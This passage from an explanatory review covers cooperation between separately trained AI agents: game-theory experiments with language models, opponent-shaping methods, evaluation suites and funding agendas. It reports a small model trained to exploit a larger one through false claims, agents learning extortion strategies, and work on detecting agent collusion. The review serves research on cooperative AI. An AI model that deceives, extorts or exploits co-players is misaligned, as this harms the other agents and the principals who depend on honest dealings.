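Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, avoided that difficulty by stating the rules and varying only the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. If nobody contributes, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 for certain. Meeting the target is therefore better for the group only if $p$ is above 1/2.

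Groups of six copies played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

No model averaged more than 20 over these risk levels, which is what a group that never contributed would average. The best possible average is 25.5. Four of the five models still look cooperative if we count only how often they reached the target. Four models contributed even at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent. Grok kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen typically contributed 2 in each round until the last and then nothing, so its groups fell just short of the target. By contrast,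 groups of people in the original experiment with this game reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90 per cent and in none at 10 per cent.

The models also responded poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted players, for a total of 1,000 games. The models made the best possible sequence of moves in only 186 games, and in all of those the best play was to pay an equal share, which the models tended to do anyway.

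Mixed groups, which are closer to a world of rival developers, could be fragile. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although groups made up only of Gemini players always reached it. If each Gemini player contributes 20 and Qwen contributes 18, the pool is 2 short. With a 90 per cent risk of losing whatever they held back, each Gemini player then keeps 2.0 on average and Qwen keeps 2.2, so Qwen does better than the rest of its group even though holding back 2 units causes it to lose almost everything on average.

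This matters if users copy whichever agent earns most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this copying using the payoffs they had measured. In a population of six agents, copying favoured Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, groups in that population reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if each model was equally likely to be chosen. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents also compared themselves with members of successful groups.

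These results come from one game, played ten times per condition. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of the wasted contributions may have resulted from arithmetic errors.

### Whether a cooperative start is enough

Language models learn social norms from human text, and developers then train them to be helpful. This may make them cooperative enough that the failures of agents trained from scratch no longer matter. Huynh and colleagues cite research in which models were more cooperative than people, but also a study in which reasoning models free-rode on others' contributions.

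The iterated prisoner's dilemma of Piche and colleagues tests this objection most directly, since every model started above the greedy payoff and none stayed there. The payoffs explain why good habits gave so little protection. If a co-player cooperates with probability $q$ whatever the agent does, defecting gains the agent

$$\big[5q + 1(1-q)\big] - 3q = 1 + q$$

per round. The gain is 1 against a player that always defects and 2 against one that always cooperates. A cooperative habit therefore makes defection more profitable for the other side, unless it comes with a readiness to retaliate.

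Piche and colleagues also showed that one agent can learn to profit from another's good habits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against a much larger model with frozen weights, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the large model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Each run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, so far more people could do this kind of training than just the few companies that build leading models.

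A principal can also tell a model to be selfish. Huynh and colleagues added a statement to the prompt that only the player's own final payoff mattered, and its effect depended on the level of risk. At zero risk, where every contribution is a loss, it cut Claude's average contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.1 to 4.8, while Grok still contributed 36.7. At 10 per cent risk, a player that contributes nothing keeps at least 36 of its 40 units on average, yet Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20, which strong risk aversion could explain. At 90 per cent risk, four of the five models contributed at least an equal share, and only Qwen contributed much less, about 10 units. But at that risk a selfish player should contribute its share if the others do, because it then keeps 20 units for certain, whereas if it contributes nothing and the group fails,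 it keeps only 4 on average. The instruction therefore largely overrode the cooperative habit in most of the models that had contributed at zero risk, where contributing was plainly pointless.

The objection is strongest for finished models that receive no further training to succeed in dealings with others. Their habits can persist, and in some games those habits work well. The objection is much weaker once developers train agents on the results they achieve for their principals, and competition gives developers a reason to do this.

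### From small games to deployment

Another reason for doubt is that the games have few players and fixed rules, and their agents can't sign contracts or lose customers. Some of these simplifications matter less than one might expect. Agents ended up defecting in a game with two moves, on grids where they had to learn how to cooperate, and in conversations about private information. In Trust-and-Split, the agents could talk before every decision and check afterwards whether the other had lied, but plain training still made them greedy.

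The objection that the experiments lack contracts and reputations is harder to dismiss. It makes them a poor guide to markets where such institutions already bind the people or organizations the agents act for, though they are a better guide to new settings without these institutions. The premise still stands because it concerns the effect of separate training by itself, but the objection limits how much harm one can predict from it.

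The choice of games also limits what the experiments can show about how often bad outcomes occur. Researchers who want to study social dilemmas build games that contain them, so a high failure rate partly reflects which games they chose. In Gathering, the same learners fought or coexisted peacefully depending on how fast the apples grew back. Separately trained agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

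Piche and colleagues describe a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025, programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. Each operator gained by downloading quickly, but none could download from a site that had crashed. However, the websites and their users suffered much of the harm, and there is no evidence that the programs had learned this behaviour from rewards. The case shows that automated systems with different owners can overuse a shared resource, but not that separate training was the cause.

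## What a solution must achieve

Getting two agents to cooperate in an experiment is not hard. When Piche and colleagues trained a language model on the sum of both players' rewards, it came close to the best possible result. But principals who reject a shared reward will also reject an agent that leaves them worse off, and an agent that cooperates with its training partners may fail to cooperate with others. A solution must therefore raise the agents' joint return and still be one that a self-interested principal would choose to deploy. It must also resist exploitation, work with co-players the agents never trained with, and keep working in large populations.

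### Putting numbers on the tests

A simple measure of joint return is the share of the possible gain that the agents capture:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i V_i - \sum_i V_i^{\text{selfish}}}{\sum_i V_i^{\text{best}} - \sum_i V_i^{\text{selfish}}}$$

The selfish sum is the total reward agents get after each trains on its own reward, and the best sum is the highest total they could reach. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish sum is −4 and the best sum is −2, so mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. If A cooperates and B defects, the score is 0.5, even though A's principal is worse off than under mutual defection.

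Hughes and colleagues think no single number can describe a group with mixed motives, so they report several. One of them is equality, which for $N$ agents with returns $R^i$ is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}.$$

In the Escape Room, returns of 10 and −1 give an equality of 0.39. A transfer of 5.5 from the agent with the higher return to the other raises equality to 1 and leaves the total return at 9.

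For deployment, suppose everyone else releases policy $\pi$. A principal has no reason to release anything else if

$$V_i(\pi, \pi, \dots, \pi) \geq V_i(\pi', \pi, \dots, \pi) \quad \text{for every alternative } \pi'.$$

This is the Nash condition applied to the principals' choice of agent. It doesn't explain how $\pi$ becomes common. An early adopter mostly meets selfish agents, so it also matters what share of the population must use $\pi$ before a principal does better by adopting it.

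Exploitability compares the best return a principal can guarantee itself with the worst its agent might end up with:

$$X(\pi_i) = \max_{\pi_i'} \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Researchers measure how an agent copes with strangers by keeping some co-players out of its training and averaging its results against them. For large groups, Hughes and colleagues use a *Schelling diagram*, which shows how one agent's payoff from cooperating or defecting depends on the number of others who cooperate. Let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when $\ell$ agents cooperate. Full cooperation among $N$ agents is stable if $R_c(N) \geq R_d(N-1)$.

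### Always cooperating and tit-for-tat

In the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.99, three simple agents have these returns:

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against constant defection | Best return for a principal that switches while the co-player keeps this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Always cooperates | −100 | −300 | 0 |
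| Tit-for-tat | −100 | −201 | −100 |

No single test is enough. Nobody can exploit an agent that always defects, and no principal gains by abandoning it, but it captures none of the joint gain. An agent that always cooperates captures all of the joint gain but fails the other two tests, because its exploitability is 100 and a principal gains 100 by switching to defection.

Tit-for-tat does well on all three. A defector can take advantage of it only in the first round, so its exploitability is 1. It can also spread from a small base. If a share $s$ of the population uses tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns more when

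$$-100s - 201(1-s) > -198s - 200(1-s), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s > \tfrac{1}{99}.$$

A tit-for-tat share of just over 1 per cent of the population is enough because each pair plays for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.6, the share must be more than two thirds.

Dafoe and colleagues credit tit-for-tat with four virtues: it starts by cooperating, it punishes defection, it returns to cooperation when the other player does, and it is simple enough for others to work out what it will do. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating between cooperation and defection. Further mistakes can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, each player averages −1.5 per round, however rare the mistakes are, losing half the gain from cooperating.

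A more generous version sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it does so with a probability of 0.1, it ends such a feud after about ten rounds on average, but its return against constant defection falls to about −211. A co-player has reason to cooperate only if defecting lowers the chance of cooperation in the next round by more than 0.505, so the probability of cooperating after a defection must stay below about 0.495.

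With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat is not a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which would require that following it be the best choice after any history of play. Conitzer and Oesterheld state this, though Dafoe and colleagues call it subgame-perfect. Suppose B has just defected once. If both players then follow tit-for-tat, A's retaliation starts the feud and leaves A with about −149, whereas letting the defection pass would restore cooperation and give A −100. An agent that can work this out has a reason not to carry out its threat to retaliate.

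### Adding the co-player's reward

Another way to build a cooperative agent is to change what it wants. Suppose A's developer trains it on its own reward plus $w$ times B's reward. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A then acts on these values:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | $-1 - w$ | $-3$ |
| **A defects** | $-3w$ | $-2 - 2w$ |

Cooperating beats defecting by $2w - 1$ in both columns, so it is A's best choice whatever B does when $w$ exceeds 1/2. The same threshold applies to principals who care about each other, but here A's principal may not care about B at all. If B is selfish, it defects, and A's principal gets −3 instead of the −2 a selfish agent would have earned. If B has the same concern for A, both principals get −1, but either could get 0 by switching to a selfish agent. The weighted agent therefore fails on exploitation and deployment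 for the same reason as an agent that always cooperates.

The right weight also depends on the game. With general payoffs, A cooperates with a cooperator if $w > (T-R)/(R-S)$ and with a defector if $w > (P-S)/(T-P)$. Both thresholds happen to be 1/2 here. In the version that Piche and colleagues used, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 2/3 and 1/4. In that game, an agent with $w = 0.5$ would defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is nearly the opposite of what a principal would want.

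A's developer also needs to know B's rewards, which B's principal can exaggerate, just as it could with a global reward. A weight of 0.2 is normally too little to make A cooperate, but if B's principal triples the rewards it reports, A behaves as if its weight were 0.6 and cooperates. B can then defect for a payoff of 0.

### Guilt and envy

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a form of concern for others that depends on who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues adapted it to learning agents in 2018, in one of the early attempts to build social preferences into them. An agent's utility is its own payoff minus two penalties:

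$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \Big( \alpha_i\,[r_j - r_i]_+ + \beta_i\,[r_i - r_j]_+ \Big),$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures dislike of earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. The weight $\beta_i$ measures dislike of earning more, which they liken to guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator ends up 3 ahead, and guilt lowers its utility from 0 to $-3\beta$. Cooperating gives −1, which is better if $\beta$ is above 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives $-3 - 3\alpha$ and defecting gives −2, so the agent defects. Enough guilt therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, where each agent cooperates if it expects the other to. With $\beta = 0.6$ and no envy ($\alpha = 0$), A cooperates if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is above 0.56. If $\alpha$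 is 1, this threshold rises to 0.83, because envy makes it worse to be the only cooperator.

This looks safer than a fixed weight on the other's reward, but only if the agent can predict what its co-player will do. In longer games it also has to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Hughes and colleagues gave every agent a running total of each player's rewards, with older rewards fading:

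$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast they fade. The penalties apply to differences in these totals. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The low value of $\beta$ isn't comparable with the threshold of 1/3, because a difference of one apple goes on counting for many steps.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup but helped only a little in Harvest. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly discover that cleaning helps the others catch up. In Harvest, it would have to learn to leave apples alone, and its guilt is a noisy signal because it depends on the changing position of the apples. Envy worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent among five could keep the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. It helped less in Cleanup, because fines did nothing to make cleaning attractive.

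Neither version passes all the tests. The fines in Harvest consumed a large part of the group's gains. Each fine would also reduce the return to the policing agent's principal, while all five principals would benefit, so each would prefer someone else to supply the policing agent. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup needed a population made up mostly of them.

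Envy can also destroy value. In one small game, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so, while purely selfish agents never did.

### Cooperating only with the right program

Both kinds of built-in concern would be safer if an agent could check what kind of agent its co-player is before cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a *program game* in which two people, Alice and Bob, each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. This setting captures the deployment test well because it treats the choice of program as the game to be analyzed.

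The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. When Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets −1, and anyone who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most −2. Nobody can exploit the program, but changing a single character ends cooperation, so it is nearly useless between agents from different developers.

*ϵGroundedFairBot*, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, needs no exact match. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. The small chance of cooperating outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Suppose Bob submits this program and Alice's program cooperates with probability $p$. Bob's then cooperates with probability $0.01 + 0.99p$, and Alice expects

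$$-2 - p + 2(0.01 + 0.99p) = -1.98 + 0.98p.$$

Alice does best with $p = 1$. If her program always defects, Bob gets −2.01, so he risks only 0.01.

In theory, this program passes the tests for joint return, deployment and exploitation, and it can handle many programs it has not encountered before. In practice, two copies playing each other need about 100 nested simulations on average, which would take a lot of computing power if each were a run of a large model. Copying the other player's move also makes no sense when the players have different roles, such as buyer and seller. Rival firms would also have to disclose their code and prove that they are running the version they disclosed. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the approach relies on the designers' reasoning, and that a learning agent should ideally discover such a policy for itself.

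### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

Most agents can't read each other's code, so they have to judge strangers by their behaviour. The best-known test of this for reinforcement learning is Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), each scenario combines a *substrate* (the map and rules of a game) with a *background population* of ready-made agents. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, may train on the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they don't meet the background agents until the test.

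In each scenario, the focal agents are either the majority (*resident* mode) or the minority (*visitor* mode). A resident that always cooperates could do well among other cooperators but badly when a few defectors join. A visitor has to recognise how the majority behaves and fit in with it.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) defines the score as the average return of the focal agents. This leaves out the background agents' returns, so it can reward exploitation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a focal agent among unconditional cooperators would score 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. The rules also allow developers to show each agent its co-players' rewards and observations during training. Melting Pot therefore measures how agents perform with unfamiliar agents, whether or not self-interested principals would have trained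 them that way.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found signs of this weakness in a public contest. Twenty-three teams took part, and in the final phase the organisers tested their entries on 51 unseen scenarios. Tešić and colleagues estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and the kinds of cooperation each scenario demanded. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that demanded no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used a hard-coded policy for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

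The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: coordinating on a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Agents state in ordinary language what they try to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens. Contestants didn't know which situations or co-players the final test would contain. The background agents followed familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

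Smith and colleagues wanted cooperation that resists non-cooperative strategies, stays stable where possible, and changes only for the better. Their scoring method measures the proportion of agents in a scenario that end up playing jointly cooperative strategies. A visitor therefore can't score well by exploiting the others, as it can in Melting Pot. The method also avoids comparing one party's gain with another's loss, although someone has to decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative.

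Some entries had moderate success in negotiation but did much worse in complicated coordination problems where an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The agents used models that are now two years old, so newer ones may do better.

Two features of the contest limit what we can conclude from a high score. Contestants submitted only the software around the language model, so that bigger budgets couldn't buy better models. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the differences between models that would matter most when rival firms' agents meet. The organisers also chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal only if others gained too. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent would want to know how it fares when agents can gain by defecting.

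### From two agents to many

Larger groups create problems that two-player tests don't reveal. The prisoner's dilemma extends to $N$ agents if each cooperator loses 1 and the others split a benefit of 2 equally. When everyone cooperates, each agent gets 1, but a lone defector would get 2. Unconditional cooperation is therefore unstable, because an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the size of the group.

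Reciprocity weakens as the group grows. With 101 agents, one agent that withholds cooperation for a round lowers a defector's payoff by only 0.02, and lowers the payoff of each of the 99 others by the same amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, at least 51 agents would have to retaliate for a round to make a single defection unprofitable. The agents could instead agree to cooperate only if everybody did so in the previous round. But if each agent makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of rounds will be free of mistakes.

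Whether built-in concern for others leads an agent to cooperate depends on how the developer scales it. If the weight $w$ applies to the sum of the others' rewards, it still has to exceed 1/2. If it applies to their average, $w$ has to exceed 50, because cooperating raises that average by only 0.02.

Information about past behaviour can help a large group target defectors. Conitzer and Oesterheld report a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network learn from their neighbours who has defected and can then refuse to cooperate with the defector. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everyone to no one. A system that works in a trial could therefore fail after a small change. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* calls for research on such sudden shifts in populations of AI agents, and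 on how an individual agent's tendency to cooperate or susceptibility to manipulation affects the whole population.

### How the research agendas divide the work

Dafoe and colleagues organise research around four capabilities and use a small game to illustrate the need for each. For *understanding*, they imagine two researchers choosing between projects C and D. The second always prefers C, and the first mainly wants to work with the second. Given their payoffs, the first should choose C only if the second is more than 52 per cent likely to do so. If the first doesn't know the second's preferences and guesses 50 per cent, the first will choose D, leaving both worse off. *Communication* helps in Stag Hunt, where each hunter needs to know what the other intends. *Commitment* means being able to bind oneself, for instance to cooperate if and only if the other player does. *Institutions* are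 rules and norms that change the game, and can include contracts and payments.

The first three capabilities mostly belong to individual agents, whereas institutions are usually designed by a planner who looks after a whole population. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important problem. The failures of simple agents on deployment and scale partly support this view.

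*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) focuses more on preventing disasters than on achieving everyday gains. It covers AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and the wars, threats and extortion that could arise between the parties that use them. In such conflicts, the ability to commit can also be dangerous. In Clifton's example, the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both drivers therefore want to commit first, and if both do, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton wrote the agenda, has since made the same point about AI systems that commit to incompatible demands.

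Clifton also looks for ways to settle disputes peacefully. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 10, the first has a 0.6 probability of winning a war, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. The first can then expect 4 from a war and the second 2. If they let a trusted simulation with the same odds decide instead, they can expect 6 and 4. This works only if they agree on the odds and honour the result, which is why Clifton gives so much attention to private information and credibility. He also discusses the *surrogate goal*, something harmless that an agent is built to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent's principal values.

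Conitzer and Oesterheld concentrate on theory, particularly what changes when the players are software. They begin with a game in which almost perfectly aligned agents still fail. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7, and their joint service is only as good as the lower choice. Each agent's payoff is the service's quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing lower than the other, or 2 for a tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to choose lower exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Adding more levels can make the bonus tiny compared with the stakes without changing this result.

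Conitzer and Oesterheld's possible remedies include repetition, cooperation between copies, program games, and *disarmament*, in which players take turns giving up options and verify each step before taking the next. Another is simulation. Suppose one player can send $10 to a second, who receives $30 and may return some of it. A selfish second player would keep everything, so the first sends nothing. But if the first can simulate the second beforehand, the second can't tell whether it is in the simulation, and may return money in case it is. These remedies create new equilibria, but they stress that agents also need a way to settle on the same good one.

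The 2026 funding call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and their partners is more practical and pays more attention to populations of agents. It has four clusters:

- *Sandboxes and testbeds* are realistic environments where agents built on leading models interact for long periods, with tools, memory and limited budgets. The funders put these first because other research is hard to compare without them.
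- *The science of agent networks* covers how groups of agents gain abilities, become unstable or fail.
- *Agent infrastructure* includes identity, reputation and commitment. The call favours testing and strengthening existing protocols such as A2A, since widely used ones are hard to replace.
- *Oversight and control* covers ways to detect harmful behaviour in a population, trace its source and intervene.

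The last cluster includes detecting collusion, so the funders treat some cooperation between agents as a danger to others. The call covers strangers and scale more directly than the earlier agendas do, but none of its listed questions is about whether a self-interested principal would choose to deploy a cooperative agent. Conitzer and Oesterheld address that question using program games, but only in small games with known payoffs.

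The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. The funders expect to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

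## Agents that take account of how others learn

Tit-for-tat does well on most of these tests, but independent learners rarely find it because they ignore what a co-player will learn from their behaviour. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what a co-player will learn, though the "opponent" may be a partner. An agent can also shape a co-player by giving it rewards, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, but the methods below work through behaviour alone.

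### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in 2017. An independent learner A adjusts its parameters $\theta_A$ to raise $V_A(\theta_A, \theta_B)$ as if B's parameters were fixed. A LOLA agent raises the return it expects after B's next learning step:

$$V_A(\theta_A,\; \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B), \qquad \Delta\theta_B = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

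where $\eta$ is the size of that step. If the step is small, this return is approximately

$$V_A(\theta_A, \theta_B) + (\Delta\theta_B)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_B} V_A(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

B's step depends on A's policy, so A can differentiate through it. The resulting direction for A's update is

$$\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A \;+\; \eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_B} V_A\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B.$$

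The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_B} V_A$ measures how much A gains when B's policy changes, and the mixed derivative measures how A's policy alters the direction in which B learns. Their product favours changes in A's policy that steer B's learning towards increasing $V_A$. Differentiating also produces a third term, which Foerster and colleagues dropped.

LOLA makes no difference in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. B's return falls by 1 for each extra unit of its own cooperation, whatever A does, so the mixed derivative is zero and both agents learn to defect.

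In the repeated game, A can respond to B. Suppose B cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. A always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation with probability $k$. Tit-for-tat is the case $k = 1$. Each cooperative move costs the player who makes it 1 and gives the other player 2, so the average payoffs per round are

$$V_A = -2 + (2-k)\,q, \qquad V_B = -2 + (2k-1)\,q.$$

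An independent learner lowers $k$, because A's return changes with $k$ at the rate $-q$. But a higher $k$ also makes cooperation more attractive to B, and the LOLA direction for $k$ includes this effect:

$$-q + 2\eta(2-k).$$

If $k$ and $q$ are both 0.5, this equals $-0.5 + 3\eta$, so A becomes more reciprocal if it expects B's learning steps to be larger than 1/6. Once $k$ is above 1/2, B's own gradient points towards cooperation.

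Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of independent learners −1.98. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat about 81 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues also let the two learning rules meet, with these average payoffs per round:

| | B learns independently | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A learns independently** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

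A's principal is better off switching to LOLA, whichever rule B uses. Unlike adopting a global reward, adopting LOLA isn't a prisoner's dilemma, at least when these two rules are the only choices. A more elaborate version that assumes the other agent uses LOLA brought no advantage, and both agents did slightly worse.

The results depend on A having access to B's parameters, which a rival firm would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tested a version of LOLA that estimates them from B's behaviour in the *Coin Game*. Two agents, each assigned a colour, collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes the other agent lose 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about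 60 per cent when they had to estimate them.

### When both agents look ahead

LOLA predicts B's step correctly only if B is an independent learner. If B also uses LOLA, its step includes a shaping term that A's prediction leaves out, and B makes the same mistake about A. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent for this reason and describes the agents' behaviour as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without being shaped itself.

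This mistake can leave both agents worse off than independent learning would. Suppose A and B take amounts $x$ and $y$ from a shared pool, and each unit taken is worth $1 - x - y$, the amount left in the pool. A's return is $x(1-x-y)$ and B's is $y(1-x-y)$. They do best jointly by taking 0.25 each, for a return of 0.125 each. Independent learners settle at one third each and get about 0.111. If A takes more, B's gradient falls and B learns to take less, so LOLA adds $\eta x$ to A's gradient and, by the same reasoning, $\eta y$ to B's. Each agent then takes more because it expects the other to take less, but neither does, and with $\eta = 0.5$ both settle at 0.4 and get only 0.08.

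*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a similar diagnosis, and its more stable rule keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped. COLA trains a neural network to find mutually consistent update rules for the two agents. These methods still need information about the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

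### Shaping over many updates

LOLA also considers only the immediate effect on B's learning. In 2022, Lu and colleagues proposed M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which treats the whole course of B's learning as one long game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that A's move in this game is to choose a policy for the next episode. The two agents play the episode, B updates its parameters, and A chooses again. A learns by trial and error, so it doesn't have to differentiate through B's learning rule. It learns to maximise its total return over all the episodes, so it can accept lower returns in early episodes to influence later ones.

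M-FOS is hard to scale because it needs one component to play and another to direct the first. In 2024, Khan and colleagues merged the two in a method called Shaper, which uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) corrects another fault. M-FOS gives the current game too much weight relative to a move's effects on later games. Learners usually play a batch of games before each update. If B averages over 100 games, one move by A has only about a hundredth of the influence on B's update that it would have if B updated after every game, but the update then changes how B plays in all 100 games of the next batch. The corrected rule, COALA-PG, credits each move with the later returns from the whole batch and scales down the return from the current game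 to match. It needs only the agent's own history of play.

The correction made a large difference. Meulemans and colleagues trained groups that contained both shapers and naive learners, without telling the shapers which kind of agent they faced. Under COALA-PG, the shapers learned to cooperate with each other. When the same networks trained with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

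In all these later methods, the agent's way of learning is part of the network that shapes others, and developers retrain that network for each game. Lee and colleagues instead train a separate update rule, called DUOS. After each match, the rule uses what happened to change the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. Once deployed, it relies only on the agent's own experience. DUOS had the highest normalised mean score in tournaments covering five games.

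### Extortion

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can shape a naive learner for its own benefit learns *extortion*, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. They showed that a player who remembers only the last round can fix a relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses this to secure a larger share of any gain over mutual defection.

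The policy with parameter $k$ is a simple case. Whatever pattern B follows, A cooperates $k$ times as often as B does in the long run. A's gain over −2 is therefore always $(2-k)/(2k-1)$ times B's gain, provided $k$ is above 1/2. With $k = 0.75$, A gains 2.5 times as much as B:

| Share of rounds in which B cooperates | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| Half | −1.375 | −1.75 |
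| All | −0.75 | −1.5 |

B does best by cooperating in every round, although it then gets −1.5 while A gets −0.75. A naive learner that follows its own gradient will learn to cooperate every time. Tit-for-tat, with $k = 1$, splits the gain equally. A value of $k$ just above 1/2 gives A almost the entire gain, but B then benefits so little from cooperating that it learns very slowly.

Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers learned such strategies against naive learners, even when the shapers started out always defecting. Shapers with a longer memory rarely defected at first, which drew the naive learner into cooperating, and then exploited the learner towards the end of its training.

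### How two extortioners come to cooperate

If A and B both use the extortion strategy with $k = 0.75$, each tries to cooperate only three quarters as often as the other. Both can do this only by never cooperating, so each gets −2. But this outcome isn't stable if the agents keep learning.

Suppose each agent also cooperates with probability 0.05 after the other has defected. When $k = 0.75$, B's probability of cooperating in the next round is 0.70 higher if A cooperates now than if it defects. Cooperating therefore lowers A's payoff by 1 in this round but raises its expected payoff by 1.4 in the next, so even A's ordinary gradient pushes it to cooperate more. The same is true for B. If $k$ rises to 0.95 for both agents, each one's average payoff rises from about −1.83 to −1.5, and at $k = 1$ it reaches −1.

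Unlike independent learning, extortion therefore gives an agent a reason to reciprocate before its co-player does. An agent first learns to reciprocate because this lets it exploit naive learners. When it meets another agent that reciprocates, it earns more by cooperating.

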